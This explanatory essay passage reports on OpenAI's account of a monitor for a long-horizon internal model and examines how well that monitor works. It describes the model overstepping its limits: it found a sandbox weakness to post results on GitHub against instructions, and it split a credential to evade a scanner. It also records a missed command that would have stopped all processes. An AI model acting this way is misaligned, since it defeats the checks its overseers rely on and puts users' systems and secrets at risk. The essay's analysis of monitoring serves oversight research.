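OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor already in use on an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. The model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI paused access to the model after it repeatedly got around restrictions.

In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for its benchmark said to submit them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into pieces that the scanner would not recognise.

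Checking each action separately could miss a plan carried out over several steps, because each step may look acceptable by itself. OpenAI's new monitor therefore reviews the whole record of a session for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue.

This is in tension with Drexler's preference for systems that treat each decision separately. A monitor with no access to the past could miss slow drift, or a harmful plan whose many steps each look harmless. Designers could give the monitor the AI's full record for each verdict but no memory of its own earlier verdicts. That would still make it hard for the monitor to coordinate with other systems over time.

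In both incidents, the model pursued its task but ignored limits on how to do it, so neither shows that its objective had changed. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember better helped. The monitor stops the model but does not restore an objective. OpenAI made its repairs separately, through training and new tests based on the incidents.

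OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out before running. That miss was harmless partly by luck, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a similar command that worked.

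OpenAI does not say what share of bad actions the monitor caught or how often it raised false alarms. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, and the company was testing its own safeguards. When it published the account on 20 July 2026, it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed, limited use. That is encouraging, but the period was too short and the use too limited to rule out rare failures.

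OpenAI says the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. Each interruption takes a reviewer's attention. Suppose a company ran 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had on its main internal platform in August, and each raised one alarm a day that took a person five minutes to review. Staffing just the first level of Hurwicz's guards would then take 2,500 hours of review every day, or more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts.
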